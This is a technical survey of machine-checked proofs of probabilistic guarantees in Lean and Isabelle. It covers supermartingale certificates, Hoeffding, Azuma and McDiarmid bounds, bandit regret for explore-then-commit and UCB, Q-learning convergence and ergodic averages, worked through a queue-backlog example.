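Bøving and Matheja note that earlier Isabelle and Rocq developments contain wp calculi without a proof that these match the program's step-by-step behaviour. Two recent logics, Eris and Tachis, build on Iris, a Rocq framework for reasoning about programs, and work with predicates instead of expected values. The papers on temporal certificates give pen-and-paper proofs of their rules. To formalize the rule for ω-regular properties in Lean, a user could start from Mathlib's trajectory measure and Lévy's upward theorem, but would also have to formalize the automata and their combination with the chain.

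### From a solver's answer to a theorem

When a solver accepts a certificate, the conclusion still depends on the soundness of the rule, the translation of the system into inequalities, and the correctness of the solver. Fioriti and Hermanns's rule, for example, was unsound. Translation errors can arise in tools such as Caesar, where users encode programs and proof rules in an intermediate language, HeyVL, through which Caesar passes verification problems to solvers. Bøving and Matheja point out that these encodings are easy to get wrong, and they proved several existing ones correct in Lean. In the process they improved the encoding for loops, so that the user checks the inequality only for the actual values of variables the loop doesn't change.

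Solvers that use floating-point numbers introduce rounding errors. If a solver proposes the base 2.3334 for the backlog instead of 7/3, the mean of *V* grows by a factor of about 1.00001 per step. A solver with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept this base, but the safety rule doesn't apply. Rounding down to 2.33 gives a function that satisfies the inequality exactly, and the bound only rises from 0.00266 to 0.00268. Z3 avoids this problem for polynomials because it calculates with exact numbers, although the user still has to trust its code.

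With a theorem in Lean, we don't need to trust the solver, because the proof checker verifies the rule, the inequalities and the step that combines them. The solver can still search for a polynomial certificate, which may take minutes, while checking the certificate means proving a few polynomial inequalities with known coefficients. Handelman's theorem, one method that Abate and colleagues use, also gives a proof of each inequality. It writes the difference between the two sides as a sum of products of quantities known to be non-negative, with non-negative coefficients, and Lean can check this identity by algebra.

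Some inequalities are too hard for automatic solvers but can be proved by hand. In one of Bøving and Matheja's examples, each round of a loop halves a number *y* or subtracts 1 from it, with equal probability, until *y* reaches 0. The expected number of rounds is at most *y* plus the binary logarithm of *y*. In Caesar, the user has to supply facts about the logarithm, possibly as unverified axioms. The Lean proof takes about 11 lines.

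A neural certificate is harder to transfer to Lean. The proof would have to include the network's weights, the bounds on how fast its output changes and the check at every grid point. The arithmetic for millions of points is simple but slow for a proof checker. Alternatively, one could write the grid check as a program and prove in Lean that it is correct. Hölzl took this approach in Isabelle for finite decision processes. Users would then have to trust the compiler, but not the program itself.

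## Bounding deviations from the mean with concentration inequalities

A supermartingale certificate bounds the probability that the backlog ever reaches 10. An operator may instead want to know how likely the backlog is to be that high at step 100, or how far the number of arrivals in a thousand steps is likely to be from 300. Concentration inequalities address both questions by bounding the probability that a random quantity, typically a sum of many small contributions, is far from its mean.

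### The Chernoff method

Let S = X₁ + … + Xₙ be a sum of independent variables with mean 0, and let ε > 0. For any t > 0:

1. Exponentiate: P(S ≥ ε) = P(exp(tS) ≥ exp(tε)).
2. Apply Markov's inequality: this is at most exp(−tε) E[exp(tS)].
3. Factor, using independence: E[exp(tS)] = E[exp(tX₁)] ⋯ E[exp(tXₙ)].
4. Optimize: choose the *t* that gives the smallest bound.

The last step needs a bound on each factor. A variable *X* is **sub-Gaussian** with parameter *c* if E[exp(tX)] ≤ exp(ct²/2) for every real *t*. A normal variable with mean 0 and variance *c* satisfies this with equality. If each Xᵢ has parameter cᵢ and *C* is the sum of the cᵢ, the best choice is t = ε/C, and

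P(S ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ε² / (2C)).

Hoeffding's lemma states that if *X* has mean 0 and lies between *a* and *b*, it is sub-Gaussian with parameter ((b − a)/2)². To prove this, let ψ(t) be the logarithm of E[exp(tX)]. Both ψ and its first derivative are 0 at t = 0. The second derivative at *t* is the variance of *X* after reweighting the outcomes in proportion to exp(tX). The reweighted variable still lies between *a* and *b*, so its variance is at most ((b − a)/2)² by Popoviciu's inequality. In the Lean community forum thread *Hoeffding's lemma*, Tsukamoto (2024) describes adding Popoviciu's inequality to Mathlib in preparation for the lemma.

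Hoeffding's inequality combines the lemma with the Chernoff method. Suppose the backlog moves without stopping and can fall below 0. Each step is 1 or −1, so its deviation from the mean has parameter 1. The mean level after 100 steps is 3 − 40 = −37, so a level of 10 or more is a deviation of at least 47. Its probability is at most exp(−47²/200), or about 0.000016. The bound also holds for the stopped variant, because a stopped backlog that is at 10 or above has never been at 0 and so has followed the same path as the unstopped one.

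Mathlib's *Sub-Gaussian random variables* contains both results. The theorem `hasSubgaussianMGF_of_mem_Icc` shows that a bounded random variable minus its mean is sub-Gaussian and gives its parameter, and `measure_sum_range_ge_le_of_iIndepFun` bounds the sum. The simplest way to use them is to build the backlog from independent coin flips. Mathlib's parameter corresponds to a variance, whereas many textbooks use its square root, so a textbook's parameter may need to be squared to match Mathlib's.

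Other methods give different bounds for step 100.

| Method | What it uses about the steps | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cantelli's inequality | variance | 0.037 |
| Bernstein's inequality | variance and largest value | 0.00003 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | range | 0.000016 |
| Chernoff with the exact E[exp(tX)] | whole distribution | 0.0000066 |
| Exact probability | whole distribution | 0.0000005 |

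Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's when large steps are rare. Suppose jobs arrive with probability 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, for a mean of 10. Hoeffding's bound on the chance of 30 or more arrivals is 0.45, because it allows for steps that vary as much as their range permits. Bernstein's bound is 0.000006, and Bennett's inequality, which is sharper still, gives 0.0000024. Karayel and Tan (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities*, prove both Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities in Isabelle.

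### From independent steps to martingale differences

If a scheduler uses the history to decide when to switch the machine to economy mode, in which the level rises with probability 0.4, the steps become dependent. Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies, and the third line of the Chernoff method fails.

Let Dᵢ be the *i*th step minus its conditional mean given Fᵢ₋₁, the information up to step i − 1. The sums Sₙ = D₁ + … + Dₙ form a martingale. Assume that Dᵢ is **conditionally sub-Gaussian** with parameter cᵢ, meaning that E[exp(tDᵢ) | Fᵢ₋₁] ≤ exp(cᵢt²/2) almost surely. The third line becomes

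E[exp(tSₙ)] = E[ exp(tSₙ₋₁) · E[exp(tDₙ) | Fₙ₋₁] ] ≤ exp(cₙt²/2) · E[exp(tSₙ₋₁)].

The equality holds because the observer knows Sₙ₋₁ at step n − 1, so exp(tSₙ₋₁) can move outside the conditional expectation. Repeating the argument for the earlier steps gives the same bound as in the independent case, and the other three lines stay the same. This proves the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which Azuma and Hoeffding proved independently in the 1960s, according to *Martingales, the Doob Martingale, and Azuma-Hoeffding Tail Bounds* (Valiant and Wootters, 2026).

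In either mode the level falls by at least 0.2 per step on average, so reaching 10 at step 100 requires a deviation of at least 7 + 20 = 27. Given the past, Dᵢ takes two values that are 2 apart, so its parameter is 1 and the bound is exp(−27²/200), or about 0.026, for any scheduler. A weaker but common version of the inequality assumes only a fixed bound on |Dᵢ|, here 1.4, which raises the parameter to 1.96 and the bound to 0.16.

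Mathlib's version of the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, `measure_sum_ge_le_of_hasCondSubgaussianMGF`, assumes conditionally sub-Gaussian steps, whereas textbooks usually assume bounded ones. Kiran (2025) asked about the textbook form in *How difficult would it be to formalise Azuma-hoeffding?*, and Degenne replied that it was not yet in Mathlib and might need a conditional version of Hoeffding's lemma. Mathlib's documentation from early 2026 lists only the unconditional lemma. However, Mathlib's definition of conditionally sub-Gaussian variables lets users fill this gap by applying the unconditional lemma to each conditional distribution.

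### One sub-Gaussian definition for both cases

In the forum thread on Hoeffding's lemma, Degenne recalled submitting a proof of Hoeffding's inequality to an older version of Mathlib. Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out that Azuma's inequality has the same proof, so it was a pity not to prove both at once. But lemmas about bounded or sub-Gaussian variables do not apply to variables that are only conditionally bounded or sub-Gaussian.

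Degenne avoided proving each lemma twice in the same way as for independence, with a Markov kernel κ from a space *T* to the outcomes and a measure μ on *T*. A variable *X* is sub-Gaussian with parameter *c* with respect to κ and μ if:

- for μ-almost every point *s* of *T*, the mean of exp(tX) under the distribution κ(s) is at most exp(ct²/2) for every *t*;
- exp(tX) is integrable, for every *t*, under the mixture of the distributions κ(s) weighted by μ.

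As before, a one-point *T* gives the plain definition, and conditional distributions given a sigma-algebra give the conditional one. Users can also apply the definition directly to the kernels that build a chain, without first forming conditional expectations.

Degenne originally required exp(tX) to be integrable only under κ(s) for almost every *s*. That is enough for the first condition to make sense, but not to prove a lemma about sums. In that lemma, one kernel produces *X*, and a second kernel, which may depend on the first result, produces *Y*. The sum X + Y is then sub-Gaussian, and its parameter is the sum of the parameters of *X* and *Y*. The proof needs integrability under the joint distribution of both stages, which does not follow from integrability at each stage separately.

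For variables with arbitrary dependence, Mathlib has a weaker lemma in which the square roots of the parameters add. The sum of 100 steps, each with parameter 1, then has parameter 10,000 instead of 100, and the backlog bound at step 100 becomes 0.90. A useful result therefore requires independence or a martingale structure.

### Functions of many independent inputs

McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from sums to other functions. Let *f* be a function of independent inputs X₁, …, Xₙ whose value changes by at most cᵢ when only the *i*th input changes. Then

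P(f − E[f] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The proof, as in Hsu's *McDiarmid's Inequality* (2024), takes the conditional expectation of *f* given the first *i* inputs, for i = 0, 1, …, n. These values form a martingale that starts at E[f] and ends at *f*. Given the first i − 1 inputs, the *i*th increment lies in an interval of length cᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma gives the parameter cᵢ²/4, and Azuma's inequality then gives the bound. Using only that the increment is at most cᵢ in absolute value gives the parameter cᵢ² and an exponent four times smaller. *Formal Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, the documentation of Robert Sneiderman's Lean package FormalSLT, reports replacing this weaker constant with the sharp one in most of the package's results.

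Suppose an operator uses 1,000 independent processing times to estimate, for every deadline *x*, the probability that a job finishes by *x*. Changing one of these times changes the largest error over all deadlines by at most 1/1,000. The probability that the largest error exceeds its mean by 0.05 or more is therefore at most exp(−5), or about 0.0067.

Two other results concern functions of independent inputs. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of *f* by a sum with one term per input. The *i*th term is the mean squared difference between *f* and its average over the *i*th input alone. Gaussian Lipschitz concentration applies when the inputs are independent standard normal variables and *f* changes by at most *L* times the distance between two inputs. It states that

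P(|f − E[f]| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−ε² / (2L²)),

whatever the number of inputs. For example, the largest of 1,000 standard normal sensor errors differs from its mean by 3 or more with probability at most 0.022.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, prove this in Lean. They start from an inequality about the entropy of functions of random signs and use the central limit theorem to transfer it to one normal variable. They then extend it to many variables with a theorem on adding up entropies. Applying the result to exp(tf/2) gives a differential inequality whose solution shows that f − E[f] is sub-Gaussian with parameter L². This works only for smooth *f*, so they approximate a general *f* by smooth functions, a step that textbooks often skip.

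### The largest of infinitely many errors

McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far the operator's largest error strays from its mean but doesn't bound the mean. One common bound on the mean uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well functions in a class can match random signs. Each data point gets an independent random sign, and each function's signed values are averaged over the data. The Rademacher complexity is the mean of the largest absolute average in the class. The mean of the largest error is at most twice the Rademacher complexity, and McDiarmid's inequality then gives a high-probability bound on the largest error. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026) proves both steps in Lean.

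In Lean, one must prove that the largest error over uncountably many functions is a random variable. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes, then extend it to classes whose index set has a countable dense subset and whose functions vary continuously with the index. For these classes, the supremum over the dense subset equals the supremum over the whole class. The operator's functions are not continuous in the deadline, since each one jumps from 0 to 1 at the recorded time. But the errors are right-continuous, so the operator can apply the countable theorem to rational deadlines and get the same supremum.

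Dudley's integral bounds the mean of a supremum by the size of the index set. Suppose the variables Xₛ have indices in a set with a distance *d* and diameter at most *D*, that one of them is always 0, and that Xₛ − Xᵣ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ²d(s, r)². Let N(ε) be the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set. In the version of Zhang and colleagues,

E[sup Xₛ] ≤ 12√2 σ ∫₀ᴰ √(log N(ε)) dε.

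The proof uses chaining. It covers the index set with balls of radius *D*, *D*/2, *D*/4 and so on, and reaches each index through a sequence of ever closer ball centres. Each stage has finitely many jumps between centres, and the mean of the largest of *N* sub-Gaussian variables with parameter *c* is at most √(2*c* log *N*). Summing these bounds over the stages gives a series that the integral bounds. Extending the bound from the centres to the whole set requires continuous paths.

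The Lean theorem also assumes that the integral is finite. Lean converts an infinite value to the real number 0, so without this hypothesis the theorem would bound the mean of the supremum by 0 whenever the integral is infinite. Zhang and colleagues spent about 500 hours supervising an AI agent that produced some 30,000 lines. Three times, the agent was trying to prove a false statement, and people detected this by constructing counterexamples.

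### What the libraries contain

| Result | Lean | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Mathlib | Isabelle's own probability library |
| Azuma–Hoeffding | Mathlib, for conditionally sub-Gaussian steps | not in Karayel and Tan's entry |
| McDiarmid | Sonoda and colleagues; FormalSLT for identically distributed inputs | Karayel and Tan |
| Bennett and Bernstein | FormalSLT, in finite settings | Karayel and Tan |
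| Efron–Stein | Zhang and colleagues | Karayel and Tan |
| Gaussian Lipschitz concentration | Zhang and colleagues | none reported |
| Dudley's integral | Zhang and colleagues; Sonoda and colleagues for Rademacher complexity; FormalSLT for finite covers only | none reported |

Karayel and Tan's entry is in the Archive of Formal Proofs. Rocq has less material of this kind. Sonoda and colleagues cite Bagnall and Stewart's 2019 generalization bound for neural networks, which is in Rocq but allows only finitely many parameter settings.

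The Lean packages overlap considerably. At least two prove McDiarmid's inequality and three contain some form of chaining. A user who needs the Gaussian bound from one package and the Rademacher bound from another has to match the packages' Mathlib versions and prove that their definitions of covering numbers agree. Moving the shared results into Mathlib would remove this work.

Some developments assume concentration bounds instead of proving them. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) presents a Lean proof of an error bound for regression that takes two concentration bounds as hypotheses. The code comments explain that these are not stated as theorems asserting that a suitable constant exists because, with the sample size and dimension fixed, one can choose a constant that makes the bound trivial.

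### Concentration bound or certificate

Single-step concentration bounds are a poor way to show that the backlog never reaches 10. Reaching 10 at step *n* requires a deviation of 7 + 0.4n, so Hoeffding's bound is exp(−(7 + 0.4n)²/(2n)). This is largest near step 17, at about 0.0037, which already exceeds the certificate's bound of 0.0027 for all steps together. The backlog can equal 10 only at odd steps, and the bounds for those steps add up to about 0.054.

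We can avoid the sum by using the exponential from the Chernoff method as a certificate. At step 17.5, where the bound peaks, the optimal *t* is 0.8. This gives exp(0.8 × (level − 10)), the certificate that the method of Henzinger and colleagues produces for the backlog. Its bound for all steps together is 0.0037. The function (7/3)^(level−10) gives a smaller bound, (3/7)⁷, because it uses the exact step probabilities. For the backlog without stopping, this bound is the exact probability.

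Concentration inequalities give better bounds for late times. Summing Hoeffding's bounds shows that the backlog is 10 or more at some point from step 101 onwards with probability at most about 0.0001. The certificate gives 0.0027 because it also covers the early steps, when most of the risk occurs.

If the deadline is fixed, applying Doob's maximal inequality to exp(tS) extends Hoeffding's bound to all steps up to the deadline without weakening it. The number of arrivals therefore stays within 50 of its mean throughout 1,000 steps with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−5) ≈ 0.987, compared with 0.916 from the variance bound.

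An estimate that must be valid at every step needs a wider margin. One can allow a failure probability of 0.05/(n(n + 1)) at step *n*, since these probabilities sum to 0.05. At step 1,000 the margin for the arrival count is then 94, instead of the 43 that suffices for that step alone. FormalSLT contains a theorem of this type for finitely many estimates at once and now also has bounds based on Ville's inequality. Proofs about bandit algorithms, which learn from random rewards, use both techniques.

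Concentration bounds are of limited use for the held backlog. Its level at step 100 is 10 or more with probability about 0.0002, over ten times the bound for the backlog without stopping. That bound does not apply here because the held level cannot fall below 0. McDiarmid's inequality does apply, since changing one coin flip changes the level by at most 2, but it gives a bound of about 0.65 because it does not account for the downward drift that keeps the queue short. For a system with this kind of feedback, a certificate or the invariant distribution is usually the better tool.

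## Proving guarantees for algorithms that learn from random feedback

Suppose an operator can send each job to one of two machines. Machine 1 completes a job correctly with probability 0.7 and machine 2 with probability 0.5, but the operator doesn't know these probabilities and sees only whether the chosen machine succeeded. This is an example of a **stochastic multi-armed bandit**, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of *K* actions, called arms, and receives a reward from a distribution that depends only on the arm. The algorithm's **regret** is the expected reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm. Each job sent to machine 2 adds 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 to the regret, and this difference is called the **gap**.

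Regret bounds are difficult to prove because past rewards determine which rewards the algorithm sees next. Suppose each job on machine 1 succeeds with probability 0.7, and the operator tries the machine once, gives it a second job if the first succeeds, and otherwise abandons it. With probability 0.3 the first job fails, and the recorded success rate is 0. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, and the recorded rate over both jobs is then 0.85 on average. The recorded rate therefore averages 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, which is below the true rate of 0.7. Hoeffding's inequality needs a fixed number of independent samples, but here the number of samples depends on the rewards, since the machine gets only one job if that job fails.

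### The interaction of an algorithm with its environment

The usual remedy in pen-and-paper proofs is to imagine that all the rewards were drawn in advance and written in a table with one column per arm. The *n*th use of an arm reveals the *n*th entry in its column. In *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber give a general definition of a learning process and then prove that the table can replace it.

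*Defining an Algorithm*, a tutorial for the Lean Machine Learning library, which now contains this framework, explains how algorithms and environments are defined. An algorithm consists of a distribution for the first action and, for each time *n*, a Markov kernel from the history up to *n* to the next action. An environment consists of a kernel from the first action to the first feedback and, for each *n*, a kernel from the history and the latest action to the next feedback. A bandit needs only one kernel ν from arms to rewards, because the reward distribution depends only on the chosen arm.

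The predicate `IsAlgEnvSeq` connects these objects to random variables. Two sequences A₀, A₁, … and R₀, R₁, … on some probability space satisfy it if they are measurable and:

- A₀ has the algorithm's initial distribution;
- given A₀, the reward R₀ has the environment's initial distribution;
- given the history up to time *n*, the next action follows the algorithm's kernel;
- given that history and the next action, the next reward follows the environment's kernel.

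Such sequences always exist, by the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. If actions and feedback take values in standard Borel spaces, any two such sequences have the same joint law, even on different probability spaces. A user can therefore prove a bound in the most convenient probability space and transfer it to the others.

The **array model** is a convenient probability space that makes the table precise. It contains an independent uniform random number for each time, which supplies the algorithm's randomness, and an independent reward drawn from ν(a) for each arm *a* and each position in that arm's column. The actions and observed rewards are functions of these values and the history. Degenne and Rauber formally prove that the resulting sequences satisfy the four conditions.

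In the array model, if the algorithm has used an arm *k* times, the arm's recorded average is the average of the first *k* entries in its column. After *t* steps, this count is random but lies between 0 and *t*. So if the recorded average is too far from the true mean, the average of the first *k* entries is too far from it for some *k* in that range. For each fixed *k*, these entries are independent, so a concentration bound applies. Adding the bounds over all *k* from 0 to *t* bounds the probability that the recorded average is too far from the true mean.

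### Regret and explore-then-commit

Let μ* be the best arm's mean, Δₐ the gap of arm *a* and N(n, a) the number of times the algorithm has used *a* in the first *n* steps. The Lean definition of regret is *n*μ* minus the sum of the means of the arms used. It involves true means rather than the rewards received, so luck doesn't lower it. Grouping the steps by arm gives the **regret decomposition**,

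regret after *n* steps = Σₐ Δₐ N(n, a),

and the remaining task is to bound how often the algorithm uses each inferior arm.

Explore-then-commit uses every arm *m* times and then always uses the one with the best average. Suppose the rewards of each arm, minus their mean, are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ². The algorithm commits to arm *a* only if that arm's total beats the best arm's total, which is *m*Δₐ higher on average. The difference of the two totals has parameter 2*m*σ², so this happens with probability at most exp(−*m*Δₐ²/(4σ²)), the constant in the Lean development. For *n* ≥ *Km*, the expected regret is then at most

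Σₐ Δₐ (*m* + (*n* − *Km*) exp(−*m*Δₐ²/(4σ²))).

Rewards of 0 or 1 have σ² = 1/4. For the two machines with *m* = 150, the chance of committing to machine 2 is at most e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, and the expected regret over 10,000 jobs is at most about 35, compared with 1,000 for choosing machines at random. But *m* = 150 suits a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 jobs. With a gap of 0.1 and a million jobs, the same *m* gives a bound of about 22,000, because the algorithm never reverses a wrong commitment.

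### UCB with two arms

The upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB, doesn't need to know the gap. According to *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011), Auer and colleagues proposed and analysed it in 2002, following Agrawal (1995). It uses every arm once. After *t* steps it then picks the arm with the largest index

average reward + √(2*c*σ² log(*t* + 1) / N(t, a)),

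where *c* is a parameter. The second term is large for arms with few uses, so the algorithm returns to an arm either because it has done well or because there is little evidence about it.

With *c* = 2, the second term of each machine's index is √(log(*t* + 1)/N). Suppose that after 100 jobs machine 1 has succeeded in 56 of 80 and machine 2 in 10 of 20. The indices are 0.70 + 0.24 = 0.94 and 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next job goes to machine 2 despite its lower success rate.

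The proof considers a step at which the algorithm picks an inferior arm *a*. Suppose that the best arm's index is at least μ* and that the average of *a* exceeds its true mean by at most the second term of its index. Since *a* has the larger index, μ* is at most the mean of *a* plus twice that term. Solving for the count gives

N(t, a) ≤ 8*c*σ² log(*t* + 1) / Δₐ².

Once the algorithm has used *a* more often than this, it can pick *a* again only if one of the two suppositions fails. For a fixed count *k*, each fails with probability at most (*t* + 1)⁻ᶜ. Summing over the possible counts gives a bound of (*t* + 1)¹⁻ᶜ for each.

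The Lean theorem `regret_le` bounds the expected regret after *n* steps by

Σₐ ( 8*c*σ² log(*n* + 1)/Δₐ + Δₐ (2 + 2 `constSum c n`) ),

where `constSum` accounts for the failures. The sum includes the best arm, whose gap is 0. A textbook would leave it out to avoid dividing by zero, but Lean defines division by zero as 0, so here the convention gives the right answer.

For the two machines, *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 2, the first term is 4 × 9.21/0.2, or about 184. The failure probabilities add up to about 9.8 for each supposition, which adds about 4 and brings the total to about 189. With a gap of 0.1 and a million jobs, the bound is about 556, compared with 22,000 for explore-then-commit with *m* = 150. When the gap is very small, the trivial bound Δ*n* is better, since no algorithm can lose more than Δ per job. Taking the smaller of the two bounds shows that, over 10,000 jobs, UCB loses at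 most about 608 on average for any pair of success probabilities.

The constants are far from the best possible. For rewards of 0 or 1, KL-UCB matches a lower bound due to Burnetas and Katehakis. For the two machines, that lower bound implies that the regret of any algorithm that does well on all bandits grows at least like 2.3 log *n*, while the Lean bound grows like 20 log *n*. The theorem also bounds only the mean regret over runs. Because regret is never negative, Markov's inequality gives a bound for a single run, but it is weak, showing only that the regret reaches 1,000 with probability at most 0.19.

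### An Isabelle theorem with contradictory hypotheses

*Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL* (Faber, 2026), an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, follows lecture notes towards a similar bound. One locale fixes a finite set of arms, their means and a best arm. Another adds a probability space, a measurable policy and the pull counts. The entry has no kernel describing how the rewards arise, and it doesn't construct the process.

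In this setting Faber proves the regret decomposition, Hoeffding bounds for a fixed number of independent rewards, and that UCB picks an inferior arm only if the best arm's index is at most μ* or the inferior arm's index is at least μ*. But the final regret theorem assumes the two steps that depend on the random number of times the algorithm has used an arm. The first is a bound on the expected number of uses, and the second is the claim that, once the algorithm has used an arm often enough, it picks that arm again with probability at most 2δ.

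The final theorem's hypotheses also contradict each other. They require every arm to have a positive gap, but the best arm is in the set of arms and has gap 0. Anything can be proved from contradictory hypotheses, and Isabelle's automation seems to have proved the theorem this way, because the last substantial step cites the facts that the best arm is in the set and that no number is less than itself. Restricting the condition to the other arms would not repair the theorem, because two more hypotheses are too restrictive. One sets a single threshold equal to a multiple of 1/Δₐ² for every arm, which forces all the gaps to be equal. The other requires the constant δ to equal 1/tᵋ for every step *t* in a range, which is possible only if the range contains at most one step.

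The referees didn't catch this, and the proof checker couldn't, because the theorem follows from its hypotheses. The Lean theorem avoids the problem because its hypotheses hold for ordinary examples such as the two machines, and because the existence theorem guarantees that there is a process to which the Lean theorem applies.

### Lean Machine Learning and other bandit results

In April 2026, Lean Machine Learning, a downstream package, presented the bounds for explore-then-commit and UCB as a first proof of concept. According to Reservoir, the compiled package grew from 6.4 megabytes then to 22 by October, so it probably now contains much more than those two results. Its latest release is from 1 December 2026.

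Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* covers three years, starting with online learning and concentration inequalities, then moving to Markov decision processes and policy gradient methods in the second year and deep reinforcement learning in the third. The developers also want to connect the definitions to executable programs. Currently, `ucbAlgorithm` is a mathematical function on histories that can be used in Lean proofs but not executed.

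Another goal for the first year is to have AI use the library to formalize a paper on bandits or online learning. Yuanhe Zhang and colleagues apply their AI-written proofs to least-squares regression, where the data don't depend on the learner's choices, and don't cover bandits.

Researchers have also begun to publish Lean proofs together with new bandit theorems. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026), which comes with a Lean formalization, studies a learner who picks *m* of *d* items at each step and sees only their total loss. An adversary who knows the past chooses the losses, so there is no fixed reward distribution. With *K* possible selections and *T* steps, the algorithm's regret is of order √(*dT* log(*K*/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper proves that, for small δ and large *T*, no algorithm can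 improve on this by more than a constant factor. Choosing 5 items out of 20 allows 15,504 selections, but the algorithm stores only 20 parameters.

### Q-learning and temporal-difference learning

In a bandit, an action has no effect on later rewards. Reinforcement learning removes this restriction by letting the learner act in a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities it doesn't know. **Q-learning** keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. After a step from *s* to *s*′ with reward *r*, it updates one entry:

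q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + αₜ (r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)).

Here γ is the discount factor and αₜ is the step size. **Linear temporal-difference learning** (linear TD) estimates the value of a fixed strategy in a similar way, but represents each state's value as a weighted sum of its features.

Shangtong Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proves in Lean that Q-learning and linear TD converge almost surely. The proofs assume that the processes are finite, the learner follows a fixed strategy, and the step sizes are αₜ = 1/(*t* + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1. For Q-learning, the table converges to the optimal values if the chain of state–action pairs is aperiodic and can reach every pair from every other. For linear TD, the chain of states must satisfy the same conditions and the features must be linearly independent.

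The proof rests on a special case of the **Robbins–Siegmund theorem**. Let zₙ be non-negative, integrable and adapted, and let Tₙ be positive numbers with an infinite sum whose squares have a finite sum. If

E[zₙ₊₁ | Fₙ] ≤ (1 − Tₙ) zₙ + C Tₙ²

for some constant *C*, then zₙ almost surely tends to 0. To see why, add to zₙ the remaining noise *C*(Tₙ² + Tₙ₊₁² + …). The sum is a non-negative supermartingale, so it converges, and so does zₙ because the remaining noise tends to 0. The supermartingale falls by at least Tₙzₙ on average at step *n*. Since its total fall is finite and the Tₙ have an infinite sum, the limit of zₙ must be 0.

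A small example is estimating the backlog's arrival probability, 0.3. The estimate *x* starts at any value, and each step moves it a fraction αₙ of the way to 1 if a job arrives and to 0 otherwise. The squared error zₙ then satisfies the inequality with Tₙ = αₙ and *C* = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so *x* almost surely tends to 0.3.

For linear TD, Zhang uses the squared distance to the limit in the same way. Q-learning needs a different distance because its average update shrinks the largest error over all table entries, but not necessarily the Euclidean distance to the optimum. The largest error is not smooth enough for the argument, so Zhang replaces it with the *p*-norm, which approaches it as *p* grows. If the average update has contraction factor γ′ and there are *M* state–action pairs, *p* must be large enough that γ′*M*^(1/*p*) is below 1. With 20 pairs and γ′ = 0.95, *p* must be at least 59.

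### Samples from a single run

In the arrival example, the noise at each step has conditional mean 0. This fails when the samples come from one run of a Markov chain, since the next state depends on the current one. Zhang follows a method that compares the estimates only at selected times, called anchors. Between two anchors the chain mixes, so the combined update is close to its average under the invariant distribution, and the remaining bias is small enough that the theorem still applies.

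The lower limit of 2/3 comes from this method. If βₘ is the sum of the step sizes in block *m*, the proof requires the first step size of the block to be at most a constant times βₘ², so at time *t*, β must be at least of order t^(−ν/2). The sum of the βₘ² therefore behaves at best like the sum of t^(−3ν/2), which is finite only if ν > 2/3. With independent samples there are no blocks, and Zhang's theorems allow any positive step sizes that satisfy the Robbins–Monro condition, meaning that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

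The standard proofs treat the average update as a differential equation and show that the estimates follow its solutions. Zhang avoided this method mainly because Mathlib contains little about differential equations or control theory. The method is also easy to get wrong. For example, an erratum withdrew one of the main results of a 2012 paper on another reinforcement learning algorithm.

Even so, Zhang needed about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project, to prove what takes one line on paper, that the conditional mean of a later sample, given the past, can be expressed using a power of the transition matrix. Mathlib's conditional expectation and trajectory measure are more general than a finite chain needs, so Zhang had to work through both constructions to reach the finite sum.

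Earlier formalizations in Rocq and Isabelle stopped at Dvoretzky's theorem, a related convergence result that covers Q-learning with a separate step-size counter for each state–action pair. Without those counters, one must also prove that the step sizes used for each pair almost surely sum to infinity.

### What convergence leaves open

The UCB theorem gives a bound for every *n*, whereas Zhang's theorems concern only the limit, which Q-learning can take very long to approach. In a process with one state, one action, a reward of 1 at every step and a discount factor of 0.99, the true value is 100. Starting from 0, Q-learning multiplies its error by 1 − 0.01αₜ at each step. Zhang's theorem covers both ν = 0.7, where the estimate comes within 1 of the true value after about 14 million steps, and ν = 0.9, where this takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps.

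Zhang expects convergence rates to follow from the same framework, at least for the mean squared error with independent samples. Bounds with exponentially small failure probabilities would also need Hoeffding's lemma, which Mathlib now has.

A rate would still describe only the accuracy of the table. Because the learner follows a fixed strategy throughout, Q-learning's theorem gives no information about regret, the reward lost while learning. An agent that acts on its own estimates as it learns changes the chain that produces its data. Zhang expects algorithms of this kind, such as SARSA and policy gradient methods, to require major changes to the framework.

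## Proving long-run averages with ergodic theorems

The held backlog runs forever, so an operator may want to know what fraction of the time it spends at level 10 or above. The invariant distribution gives a probability of about 0.00021 that the backlog is there at a given late step. An ergodic theorem shows that the fraction of time spent there in a single run almost surely tends to the same number.

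### Time averages and space averages

Ergodic theory studies a probability space with measure μ and a map *T* that moves each point one step forward in time. The map is **measure-preserving** if μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A) for every event *A*, where T⁻¹(A) is the set of points that *T* sends into *A*. Being in *A* is then as likely one step later as it is now. For example, the shift on infinite sequences of coin flips drops the first flip. A sequence whose second flip is a rise becomes one whose first flip is a rise, and both events have probability 0.3.

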